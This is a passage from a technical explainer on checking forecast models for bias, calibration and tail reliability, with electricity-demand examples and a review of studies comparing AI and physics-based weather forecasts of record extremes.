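Averages can also hide a fault confined to certain days or places. A mean error of +100 MW might come from errors that average +350 MW on weekends and zero on weekdays. Adding 100 MW to every forecast would then make the weekday forecasts worse. But dividing the data too finely produces false alarms. If the operator tested every hour of the week separately at the 5% level, a sound model would fail about 8 of the 168 tests. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on what the operator does differently in each, and to check any surprising result on later data.

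Errors at different horizons also need separate checks. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Safe Residual Correction for Multivariate Time Series*, warn that models with good average accuracy can fail badly at particular horizons or sensors. In their results for hourly data from electricity transformers, the DLinear model's mean squared error was 20% higher than the TimeXer model's for forecasts covering the next 96 hours, and 87% higher for those covering 720 hours. An operator who saw only the 96-hour scores might consider the two models nearly interchangeable.

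If a model uses too few past values and feeds its own forecasts back in to look further ahead, the original mistake grows with the horizon, as *Forecasting unstable processes* describes. Errors that shrink with the horizon are also suspicious. For a stable series, the error variance of the best possible forecasts never falls as the horizon lengthens. If three-day-ahead forecasts are consistently more accurate than one-day-ahead ones, the one-day-ahead forecasts probably use the latest data poorly.

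### Fitted data and simple benchmarks

All these checks are more informative when run on forecast errors than on residuals. A linear regression with a constant term has residuals that average exactly zero, so a bias test on them can never detect bias.

Residuals also make flexible models look more accurate than they are. If a linear regression has K coefficients and n observations, and the unpredictable part of the outcome has variance σ², the expected mean squared residual is σ²(1 − K/n). On new outcomes with the same input values, the expected squared error is σ²(1 + K/n). With 28 coefficients, 100 days of data and σ = 177 MW, these formulas give the residuals of 150 MW and new errors of 200 MW in the earlier example. With 100 coefficients, the model could fit all 100 days with zero residuals.

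Even on new data, an error of 200 MW is hard to judge without a comparison. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, treats testing against reasonable alternatives as the basis of evaluation. A common benchmark is persistence, which forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one. The improvement over a benchmark is

1 − (model's mean squared error / benchmark's mean squared error),

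which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for no improvement and negative if the benchmark wins. Lian and colleagues found that three standard statistical models did worse than persistence, with average scores between −0.65 and −0.78. Their main statistical model scored 0.07. A neural network scored 0.19, though they chose its settings by their results on the same test period, which probably flatters it. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly point out that simple methods are robust and less prone to overfitting, so losing to one is a real possibility.

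A benchmark also helps to distinguish a bad model from a difficult period. Suppose the invented operator uses the peak on the same weekday a week earlier as its benchmark, and this has a typical error of 400 MW. The model's typical error is 200 MW, so its score is 1 − 200²/400² = 0.75. A storm would probably increase both errors. When the data centres open, however, the benchmark includes the new demand after a week, while the model's mean squared error rises to 200² + 100² = 50,000 and its score falls to 0.69.

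### Whether failed checks predict worse forecasts

*Parsimony, Model Adequacy and Periodic Correlation in Time Series Forecasting* (McLeod, 1993) compares forecasts of monthly flows in 30 rivers, each with 37 to 64 years of data. McLeod and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to all but the last three years, then forecast each of the remaining 36 months one month ahead. The most accurate models had a separate equation for each calendar month, with only as many terms as they needed to pass the checks.

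A standard seasonal model, which assumes the same correlation structure all year, did not forecast very well. McLeod attributes this to a pattern that the usual checks miss. For the Saugeen River, the model passed all those checks. McLeod then calculated the lag-one autocorrelation of the model's errors separately for each calendar month, squared the 12 values, added them up and multiplied by the number of years. The result was 59.6, against a 5% limit of 21.0. This implies a typical monthly autocorrelation of about 0.28 in size, which the overall autocorrelation can hide if positive and negative months cancel out.

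For each month, the team also tried all 4,096 combinations of the previous 12 months' flows and chose the best by standard criteria that penalise extra terms. These more elaborate models forecast very poorly compared with the simpler ones.

The study supports checking errors by month, but it doesn't show how well a failed check predicts a loss of accuracy. McLeod devised the monthly check after the forecasting comparison and reports its result for only one of the 30 rivers, so it is unclear whether the rivers with the worst results on the check also had the worst forecasts.

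McLeod also describes a case in which a model with a known defect outperformed one without it. In forecasts of flows into the Lac St-Jean reservoirs in Quebec, a model that used rain and snowmelt but ignored seasonal changes in correlation had a root mean square error of 0.279 over 144 test periods. A model that handled those changes but ignored rain and snowmelt had an error of 0.301. Including rain and snowmelt therefore helped more than correcting the defect. Averaging these two forecasts with those of a third, physically based model reduced the error to 0.136, so the models' mistakes must have largely offset one another.

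Failed checks are also common. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) applies the Ljung-Box test to residuals on eight benchmark datasets and strongly rejects independence on all of them. A second model, trained to predict these residuals, improved the forecasts. Shuffling the residuals before training removed the gain, which suggests that the patterns in them contained usable information.

Lian and colleagues had less success when they trained a neural network on their statistical model's residuals and used it to correct the forecasts. The correction increased the mean squared error for all five assets, by 17.9% on average. The same kind of network beat the statistical model on all five when it was trained on the original volatility series instead, so the lag-six pattern was a correct sign that a better model existed.

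Consistent with this mixed evidence, Hyndman notes that any model will fail the Ljung-Box test given enough data, so it is more useful to ask whether a better model can be found. An operator whose model fails a check should therefore build an alternative and compare the two on later data before replacing the current model.

### Conditions not yet met

Past errors that show no bias or leftover patterns are evidence only about the conditions in which the operator collected them. For example, 200 daily errors from March to September don't show how a model performs in a northern midwinter, however many tests they pass.

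Checks of mean error and autocorrelation can also miss large errors that occur on only a few days. *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025) presents a neural network for forecasting temperature and extreme events. Its errors on test data were roughly symmetric around zero, and their autocorrelations at lags of 1 to 30 days were all within the range expected by chance. The paper cites this as evidence that the model is sound. But if a temperature model were 3°C too low on the hottest 1% of days and unbiased otherwise, its mean error would move by only 0.03°C. If those hot days were isolated, they would barely affect the autocorrelations either.

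Wang and Hyndman, whose demand intervals for Victoria had close to the intended coverage at most horizons, similarly warn that good average coverage does not guarantee good coverage in extreme temperatures or at very high demand, so costly shortfalls can still occur. An operator can at least count how many past errors came from such days. If only two did, it should size the reserve for the next heatwave as if the model were untested in those conditions.

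## Measuring whether stated uncertainty is right

An operator that buys enough reserve to cover the 95% quantile of demand expects to run short on one day in twenty. To check whether the forecasts are calibrated, the operator has to compare the stated probabilities of many forecasts with how often the outcomes occurred, because a single day with or without a shortfall is consistent with a 5% risk.

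### Where the uncertainty comes from

Quantile regression trains a model to output chosen quantiles directly. Training minimises the pinball loss, which for a quantile forecast q at level τ and an outcome y is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

The invented operator's 95% quantile is 10,329 MW. The loss is 0.95 × 100 = 95 if demand is 100 MW above this forecast, but only 0.05 × 100 = 5 if demand is 100 MW below it. Raising the forecast by 1 MW therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 when demand is above it and raises the loss by 0.05 when demand is below it. These changes cancel on average when demand is above the forecast 5% of the time, so the true 95% quantile has the lowest average loss.

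Parametric models assume a shape for the forecast distribution, such as the normal, and output its parameters. An operator can then calculate any quantile, including those too extreme to estimate directly from data, but the extreme quantiles will be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong.

Weather centres estimate uncertainty with ensembles, running a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and measuring the spread of the results. A flaw in the simulation affects every run, so the runs can agree closely and all be wrong. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) notes that distributions built from weather simulations are miscalibrated more often than not.

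Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, learn from large collections of series from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) groups them by how they express uncertainty. Chronos-2 and TiRex output quantiles, early versions of Moirai output the parameters of a mixture of distributions, Chronos-T5 gives a probability for each of several thousand value ranges, and Sundial generates sample futures.

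The form of a model's output seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) attached different output layers to the same pretrained models. A normal distribution consistently gave intervals that were too wide, while quantiles, a heavier-tailed distribution and a mixture of distributions were all about equally well calibrated.

### Scoring a whole distribution

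The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a full probability forecast with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome y was at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so developers often approximate it from nine or so quantiles. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it is simply the absolute error. The invented operator's point forecast scores 160 MW on average. A normal distribution around the same forecast, with the correct standard deviation of 200 MW, scores 113 MW.

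A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The pinball loss is proper for a quantile and the CRPS for a full distribution. Closeness to the nominal coverage is not a proper score, because a forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by issuing an extremely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an extremely narrow one on the tenth.

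Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose daily peaks vary over the year with a standard deviation of 800 MW, and a forecaster issues that same yearly distribution every day. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for scheduling because it ignores tomorrow's weather. It lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. The usual aim is therefore the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

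Proper scores reward calibration and sharpness together, so they are good for choosing between models but poor at revealing miscalibration. In the earlier case, the standard deviation of the invented operator's errors grows from 200 to 300 MW and coverage falls to 73%. If the model still assumes 200 MW, its average CRPS is 175 MW, only 3% worse than the 169 MW that the correct spread would give. The CRPS rightly ranks this overconfident model above the yearly distribution, which scores 451 MW, but gives little sign that the model's intervals are much too narrow.

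Adler and colleagues found a case of this in blood-glucose data. A standard approximation to the CRPS ranked ARIMA, a classical statistical model, above the pretrained models, although ARIMA was not the best calibrated. The ordinary CRPS is also not very informative about rare extremes, and weather forecasters have developed separate scores for those.

### Reading a histogram of past forecasts

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one observed:

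u = F(y).

If the invented operator forecasts 10,000 MW with a standard deviation of 200 MW and demand peaks at 10,150 MW, then u = 0.77. If the forecasts are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many values is flat. Other shapes point to particular faults. The table shows the share of days on which the invented operator's u would fall in different tenths of that range. The intervals are too narrow if the true standard deviation is 300 MW and the model uses 200 MW, and too wide if it's the other way round.

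| Fault | Lowest tenth | Each of the middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Intervals too narrow | 20% | 7% | 20% | U |
| Intervals too wide | 3% | 15% | 3% | Hump |
| Forecasts 100 MW too low | 4% | 9% | 22% | Rises to the right |

With little data, the histogram's shape is mostly noise. If a model is sound, each tenth will contain an average of three days out of 30, but at least one tenth will be empty about 37% of the time. An operator with a short record should use fewer bars or a formal test.

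*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) argues that deployment needs a pass or fail decision with a known rate of false alarms. The simplest version counts how many of N outcomes fell inside their intervals and compares the count with a binomial distribution. Like the Ljung-Box test, it rejects almost any model given enough data, so Valentin recommends agreeing beforehand on how much miscalibration to tolerate. For safety-critical uses, the test can reject only overconfidence and accept intervals that are too wide. That makes sense for a robot near a cliff edge, but a grid operator whose intervals are too wide pays for idle reserve, so it would probably want to test for both faults.

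### How average coverage can mislead

As in the earlier example of easy and difficult days, good overall coverage can hide failures in bad weather. Suppose six days in seven are mild, and the operator's 90% interval covers 95% of outcomes on those days. The seventh is cold, and coverage is 60%. Overall coverage is

(6 × 95% + 1 × 60%) / 7 = 90%,

exactly as intended. In a typical 70 days, the operator would see three misses on the 60 mild days and four on the ten cold ones. The total of seven looks perfect.

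This interval has marginal calibration, meaning that its stated rate holds on average over all forecasts. It lacks conditional calibration, which requires the rate to hold under each set of conditions. For a quantile forecast q at level τ, that means

P(Y ≤ q(x) | X = x) = τ for every x,

where Y is the outcome and x is everything known when the operator makes the forecast.

Valentin notes that no finite record can establish conditional calibration. Each day has its own combination of temperature, wind, weekday and recent demand, and provides only one outcome. Checking whether that outcome fell inside a 90% interval gives almost no information about the interval's coverage for that exact combination.

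The operator can still check groups of similar days. With ten cold days, it could raise an alarm at four or more misses. A model with true 90% coverage would trigger the alarm only 1.3% of the time, and the faulty model about 62% of the time. With 52 cold days in a year, the operator would almost certainly detect the fault. But if it also separates cold days by wind, weekday and hour, most groups will soon contain only a few days. The operator also can't rule out a fault in a combination it didn't think to test.

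*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* groups forecasts by the value the model predicted, which requires no choice of weather variables. For hourly air pollution, a small Moirai model's forecasts looked well calibrated on average. When the model predicted pollution peaks, however, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Its high forecasts were too high, and errors elsewhere cancelled this out in the average. The same pattern appeared for other models and datasets. A grid operator could check calibration separately for the days with the highest forecast demand.

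Errors can also cancel across the hours of a forecast. The same Moirai model forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle over the next 48 hours. Averaged over all hours, its observed frequencies were within one percentage point of the stated ones. At particular hours, they were off by up to 38 points, which matters to someone planning for a specific period such as the morning rush.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar data

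Pretrained models may have seen public benchmark data during training, which would inflate their results. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) avoids this by using two recent datasets from outside the known training collections. One contains 17 months of hourly load on Poland's national grid from 2024–25, and the other contains two hours of second-by-second vehicle counts at a road junction in Iași, Romania. The paper tests six pretrained models without further training and measures the coverage of their 80% intervals.

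On the Polish grid, TiRex's coverage stayed within four percentage points of 80% in every test. Sundial's coverage was about 35% for forecasts of the next 24 hours, however much history it received. Yet Sundial's point forecasts for the next 12 hours were among the most accurate, with an average error just under 4%, about the same as TiRex's. An operator who chose between them on accuracy alone could pick Sundial and get intervals that miss about two outcomes in three.

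Calibration also depended on how much recent history the model received. Chronos-2's coverage was 17 points off with about five days of load data and 4 points off with 26 days. Operators should therefore test calibration with the same length of history that the deployed system will use.

On the traffic data, TimesFM's coverage was close to 80% for the next ten seconds but only 7% for the next 30 minutes. Moirai's coverage fell to 24%, while coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six points of 80%. The 30-minute figures are weak evidence, because the paper's sampling rule allows only two test forecasts of that length from a two-hour recording. Adler and colleagues provide some support, finding that pretrained models become overconfident at long range when they extend a forecast by feeding their own output back in as if it were data. Longer single forecasts reduced the problem.

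Larger studies show a similar split between models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from the public benchmark GIFT-Eval, but does not check whether the models' training data overlaps with it. Sundial's 80% interval covered 40% of outcomes, close to its result on the Polish grid. For most of the other models, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies was 5 to 7 percentage points. Adler and colleagues found gaps near or below 5 points for five models on five of six datasets, most of which were not in the models' training data. On the sixth, monthly patent counts, every model was overconfident.

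Forecasting only one step ahead is easier. *RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) measured average coverage of 75% to 83% for the 80% intervals of six pretrained models. Sundial was not among them.

These studies mostly concern quantiles between 10% and 90%, while a grid operator may need the 99% quantile. In *t₀*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) report that their own model's 80% interval covered 78.4% of outcomes on GIFT-Eval. But the model only produces quantiles from 10% to 90%, and its software returns the 90% quantile when a user requests a higher one, so the supposed 99% quantile covered only 89.3% of outcomes. An operator that sized its reserve from it would run short on about one day in nine instead of one in a hundred. Extending the tails with a simple exponential curve raised coverage to 98.4%. Operators should check which quantiles a model was trained to produce before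 relying on extreme ones.

### Correcting the stated probabilities

Post-hoc recalibration corrects a model's stated probabilities using its past performance. In the earlier invented example, the operator's errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW, but the model assumes 200 MW. Over a long record, demand stayed below the model's 95% quantile on only 86% of days, and below its 99.3% quantile on 95% of days. To get a 95% quantile, the operator therefore uses the model's 99.3% quantile. For a point forecast of 10,000 MW, this raises the upper limit from 10,329 to 10,493 MW.

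In general, the corrected quantile at level τ is the model's quantile at level g(τ), where g(τ) is the value that a share τ of past PIT values fell below. Isotonic regression estimates this map directly from the observed frequencies and requires only that it never decreases. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. (Conformal methods take a different route and set the width of an interval from the size of past errors.)

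The correction assumes that the model is miscalibrated today in the same way as in the past. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests this under realistic conditions by fitting the correction on the earliest 20% of forecasts and applying it to the later ones. In one successful case, coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle rose from 77% to 91%. Across all models and datasets, isotonic regression cut the average calibration error by 37%. The reduction was 67% when the 20% came from random dates instead, so a good part of the benefit is lost when the correction is applied to a later period.

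The gains were smaller on stricter measures. The error measured separately at each step of the forecast fell by 19%, and it fell in only 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. Recalibration applies one map to every forecast, so it can't widen some intervals and narrow others at the same stated level. In the Seattle example with errors of up to 38 points, recalibration slightly increased the average error at each hour.

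The operator with mild and cold days has the same problem. Its overall coverage is already 90%, so a map fitted to all days would leave its intervals unchanged. To reach 90% on cold days, a single map would have to nearly double the width of every interval. If errors are normally distributed, coverage on mild days would then exceed 99.9%, and the operator would pay for a lot of unused reserve. A separate map for cold days would solve this, but only if there are enough cold days to fit it.

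The number of days needed depends mainly on the quantile. If the true frequency is 95% and days are independent, the standard error of the observed frequency after n days is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n). That is 4 percentage points after 30 days and 2.2 after 100. To know the frequency to within 2 points with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 456 days, or 15 months. A map for cold days alone would need almost nine years for the same precision, and demand would surely have changed by then. For the 99% quantile, there is a 37% chance that 100 days of data would contain no exceedance. Correlated errors make all these periods longer.

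Published experiments don't establish the minimum amount of data needed. The 2026 comparison left out datasets with fewer than 50 forecasts, so the map could be based on as few as ten forecasts, but each covered several time steps. The comparison did not test how performance changes with the amount of data.

An operator with a short record can use a simpler correction that relies on stronger assumptions. If its errors are normal and independent, 30 days are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 13%, and it can rescale every interval by that one number. Stronger assumptions can also help in the tails. In the 2026 comparison, the maps were fitted on quantiles from 10% to 90% and then applied to the 1% quantile. Isotonic regression increased the average error from 7.7 to 10.3 percentage points because it had no information beyond the 10% level. Platt scaling extended its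 curve past that level and cut the error from 7.7 to 3.9 points, which is still large for an event that should happen 1% of the time.

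## Uncertainty about rare extremes in weather forecasting

A grid operator may wait years for enough data to check its 99% quantile. Weather forecasters can shorten the wait by pooling data from many places. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. They checked each cell twice a day in 2020 for temperatures above the highest value for the same cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, and found 162,751 heat records. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days.

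### Judging forecasts only by the extremes

It seems natural to test forecasts of extremes on the days when extremes occurred, but this penalises even a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose that ŷ is the average of all the outcomes that are possible given what the forecaster knows. Outcomes above and below ŷ then cancel over many days. Keeping only the outcomes above a threshold t discards more of the low ones, so

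E[y − ŷ | y > t] > 0,

and the forecasts look too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that, for given forecast information, raising the threshold can never shrink this apparent shortfall and usually increases it.

The invented operator's daily peaks vary over the year with a standard deviation of 800 MW, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 200 MW. If both are normally distributed, even a perfect forecast of each day's expected peak is on average 103 MW too low on the 5% of days with the highest demand, and 133 MW too low on the top 1%. An operator who checked only those days could mistake this error for the effect of new data centres. Selecting the days with the highest forecast demand avoids the problem, because a perfect forecast has an average error of zero on those days.

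Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. If the public judges a forecaster only after disasters, the forecaster does best by always predicting one. In a simulation of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, they made a deliberately bad forecast by adding 2.5 to every perfect one. This raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all cases. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

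### Scores and checks for the tail

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every day in the test but scores only the part of the forecast above a threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx, for x from t upwards.

This is the ordinary CRPS with the range below t left out. It remains a proper score as long as the analyst chooses t without looking at the outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a record of 40°C and a normal forecast with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score is 1.45°C. If it stays below 40°C, the score is 0.60°C, whether the temperature is 39°C or 30°C. A forecaster who always predicts records is therefore penalised for each false alarm.

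A forecast can score well even if its tail, which describes the probability of extremes, is wrong. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. They extend the proof to show that combining several scores doesn't solve this problem. They instead propose checking tail calibration, which has two parts.

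The first part is how often extremes occur. The occurrence ratio is

number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t.

If the forecast probabilities add up to 20 over a year and demand exceeds the threshold on 30 days, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts underestimated the probability of extremes. A ratio near 1 is necessary but not sufficient for reliable probabilities, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, as they can with average coverage.

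The second part is how severe the extremes are once they occur. For each outcome above t, the analyst calculates

v = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

a PIT value for the tail alone, whose histogram should again be flat. Suppose the invented operator's threshold is its 95% quantile, and demand reaches the 99% quantile. Then v = (0.99 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.8, so the forecast implied that 80% of exceedances would be smaller. If most values of v are close to 1, the forecast's tail is too light.

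For an ensemble, forecasters also report the share of records that lie above every member. This measure is easy to understand, but it is based only on records that occurred, so a forecaster can improve it by exaggerating the extremes. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. If the true chance of a record is 1%, a 50-member ensemble has no member above the old record about 60% of the time.

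### The dispute over AI weather models

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion. They mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time.

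The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models implicitly cap their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They tried several ways to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. In one test, limited to cases where HRES and GraphCast both predicted a record, HRES still did better.

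Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison is between forecasts of different quantities. Developers typically train AI weather models of this kind to minimise squared or absolute error, which makes them forecast the mean or median of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES produces one possible outcome. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, a perfect forecast of the average would be 39°C and would never exceed a 40°C record, while a single realistic simulation would exceed it half the time.

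This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but something else must also have contributed to HRES's smaller errors on them. If each HRES forecast were a random draw from the distribution whose average an AI model forecasts, both would fall short of records by the same amount on average. HRES's squared error would be larger, because the draw adds its own variance.

One candidate is that HRES predicts too many heat records, which a test on observed records rewards. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a team that includes the lead author of the original study, scored HRES and three AI models against the same data for 2022. Their published rates imply the following counts for every 100 heat records, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead pooled:

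| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES predicted 26 more records than Aurora but also gave 88 more false alarms. A service that issued a warning whenever the forecast passed the record would prefer HRES only if it considered a missed record more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. It could also use Aurora and warn when the forecast was slightly below the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms.

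The ranking of the models in this study depended on the score. HRES was generally best when Biegert and colleagues counted only errors on observed records. At longer lead times, it ranked worst on a threshold-weighted squared error, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. All the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, and most of the difference between them came from miscalibration.

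The comparison can also depend on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and HRES against the analysis that supplies its own starting conditions. They also scored HRES and operational versions of two AI models against that analysis alone, and HRES still won. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against both datasets. For heat records two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4°C against either dataset, while HRES's was 2.3°C against ERA5 and 0.9°C against its own analysis. The winner also changed with the dataset when they used only cases in which both models predicted a record.

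HRES's advantage on observed wind records held for every dataset used. The original finding is therefore better supported for wind than for heat, although selecting only cases where a record was observed still favours a model that predicts records often.

### Probabilistic forecasts of heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested only forecasts that give a full range of outcomes, so they did not compare an average with a single run. The forecasts covered temperatures over land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has 50 members, a statistically corrected version of it, and two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 with 64 members and WeatherGen with 56. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

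The table gives their main results for records. The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). The occurrence ratios and Brier scores are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Forecast | Records above every member | Occurrence ratio | Brier score improvement on ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
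| ECMWF ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |

The ECMWF ensemble predicted about 68 records for every 100 that occurred, while WeatherNext2 predicted about 103. Both AI models were also well calibrated for severity. Larger ensembles have a slight advantage in the first column, but having 64 members instead of 50 cannot explain a gap this wide. Wessel and colleagues also adjusted the Brier scores for ensemble size.

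During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London at midday UTC on 19 July was higher than every member of the ECMWF ensemble had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. They were not better in Brussels, where they at first predicted too much heat and their forecasts improved only as the day approached.

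These results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and WeatherNext2's developers had fine-tuned the model on the same analysis. The analysis contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage mostly shrank, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

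Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent test, because the developers did not train the AI models on them directly. WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. But 50–52% of station records were still higher than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the ECMWF ensemble, a much smaller advantage for the AI models than in the table. The high miss rates may be partly due to forecasts for whole grid cells smoothing out local heat.

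### Far beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts of weather that broke records by a wide margin. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They divided each margin by the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly maximum (or minimum, for cold), so that a given margin was about equally unusual in different climates.

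Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores at the old record were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage for heat fell to 2–10%. For wind at two days, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, scored 29% worse.

When the threshold was set two standard deviations above the old heat record, the AI ensembles' advantage in two-day forecasts rose to 55–62%. This counts against a hard cap on their predictions at the edge of the training data. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because temperatures passed that threshold in only 28 combinations of place and time, and the ECMWF ensemble scored worse mainly because of false alarms, having predicted about eight times as many. For the 28 cases, WeatherNext2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than ECMWF's. Selecting cases by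 outcome partly explains this gap, but the AI ensembles' better overall score is still not evidence that they forecast the hottest events better.

The cold results provide better evidence of skill on real extremes. In the 203 cases beyond the same margin, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext2's score averaged 0.38°C, against 0.74°C for ECMWF's.

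The ECMWF ensemble appears to predict too few heat records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other. The studies used different grids, thresholds and reference data, and Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that using ERA5 as their reference may have penalised the ECMWF ensemble. When scored against ECMWF's analysis instead, three of the four AI ensembles were generally worse than ECMWF's at the threshold set by the old heat record, but mostly better at thresholds further above it.

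Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble beyond their training data, and according to Physics World the team is now testing such models. In a press release from KIT (2026), where two of the researchers are based, one of the team called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. For heat, the October studies suggest that good AI ensembles can do at least as well as physics-based ones, and often better. But both studies cover only 2022, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Wessel and colleagues also caution that tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall may be too rare for this kind of test. A flood agency therefore can't assume that AI ensembles that forecast heat well are also reliable for the rain that would cause a record flood.

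### Correcting an ensemble's tail

Weather services rarely use a raw ensemble, because its members tend to agree too closely. Over short lead times, the spread of ECMWF's temperature ensemble was only 65–70% of its typical error. Statistical post-processing corrects this using past forecasts. Wessel and colleagues fitted a normal distribution for each place and lead time, with

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + a seasonal term

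variance = c + d × (ensemble variance).

Wessel and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2022. As the table shows, the correction cut the share of records above every ensemble member from 39–45% to 9–16%, about as low as for the AI models, but it predicted roughly 139 records for every 100 that occurred. The Brier score still improved by 14%, so the reduction in misses outweighed the extra false alarms. They suggest that the normal distribution's tail is too heavy for record temperatures.

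In other cases, the chosen distribution has too light a tail. Allen and colleagues corrected one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for maxima. Both looked well calibrated overall, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better. But its tail was far too light above 10 mm of rain, so a forecaster relying on the usual checks would have chosen the worse model for heavy rain.

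The extreme value version was much better in the tail, but at each of the three thresholds it still failed a test of either occurrence or severity at the 5% level. The tests treated the more than 81,000 forecasts as independent, and with that many, even a small fault can cause a failure.

Developers can also give extremes more weight when training a model. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on wind speeds at 124 UK stations, treating anything above 12.5 m/s as extreme. Adding a direct penalty for tail miscalibration when training a simple statistical model cut that miscalibration by 65%, but made the CRPS 5% worse and nearly tripled the overall miscalibration, which had been small. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead cut tail miscalibration by 45% and barely worsened the ordinary CRPS. *Improving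 probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) found a similar trade-off between forecasts of ordinary and extreme winds.

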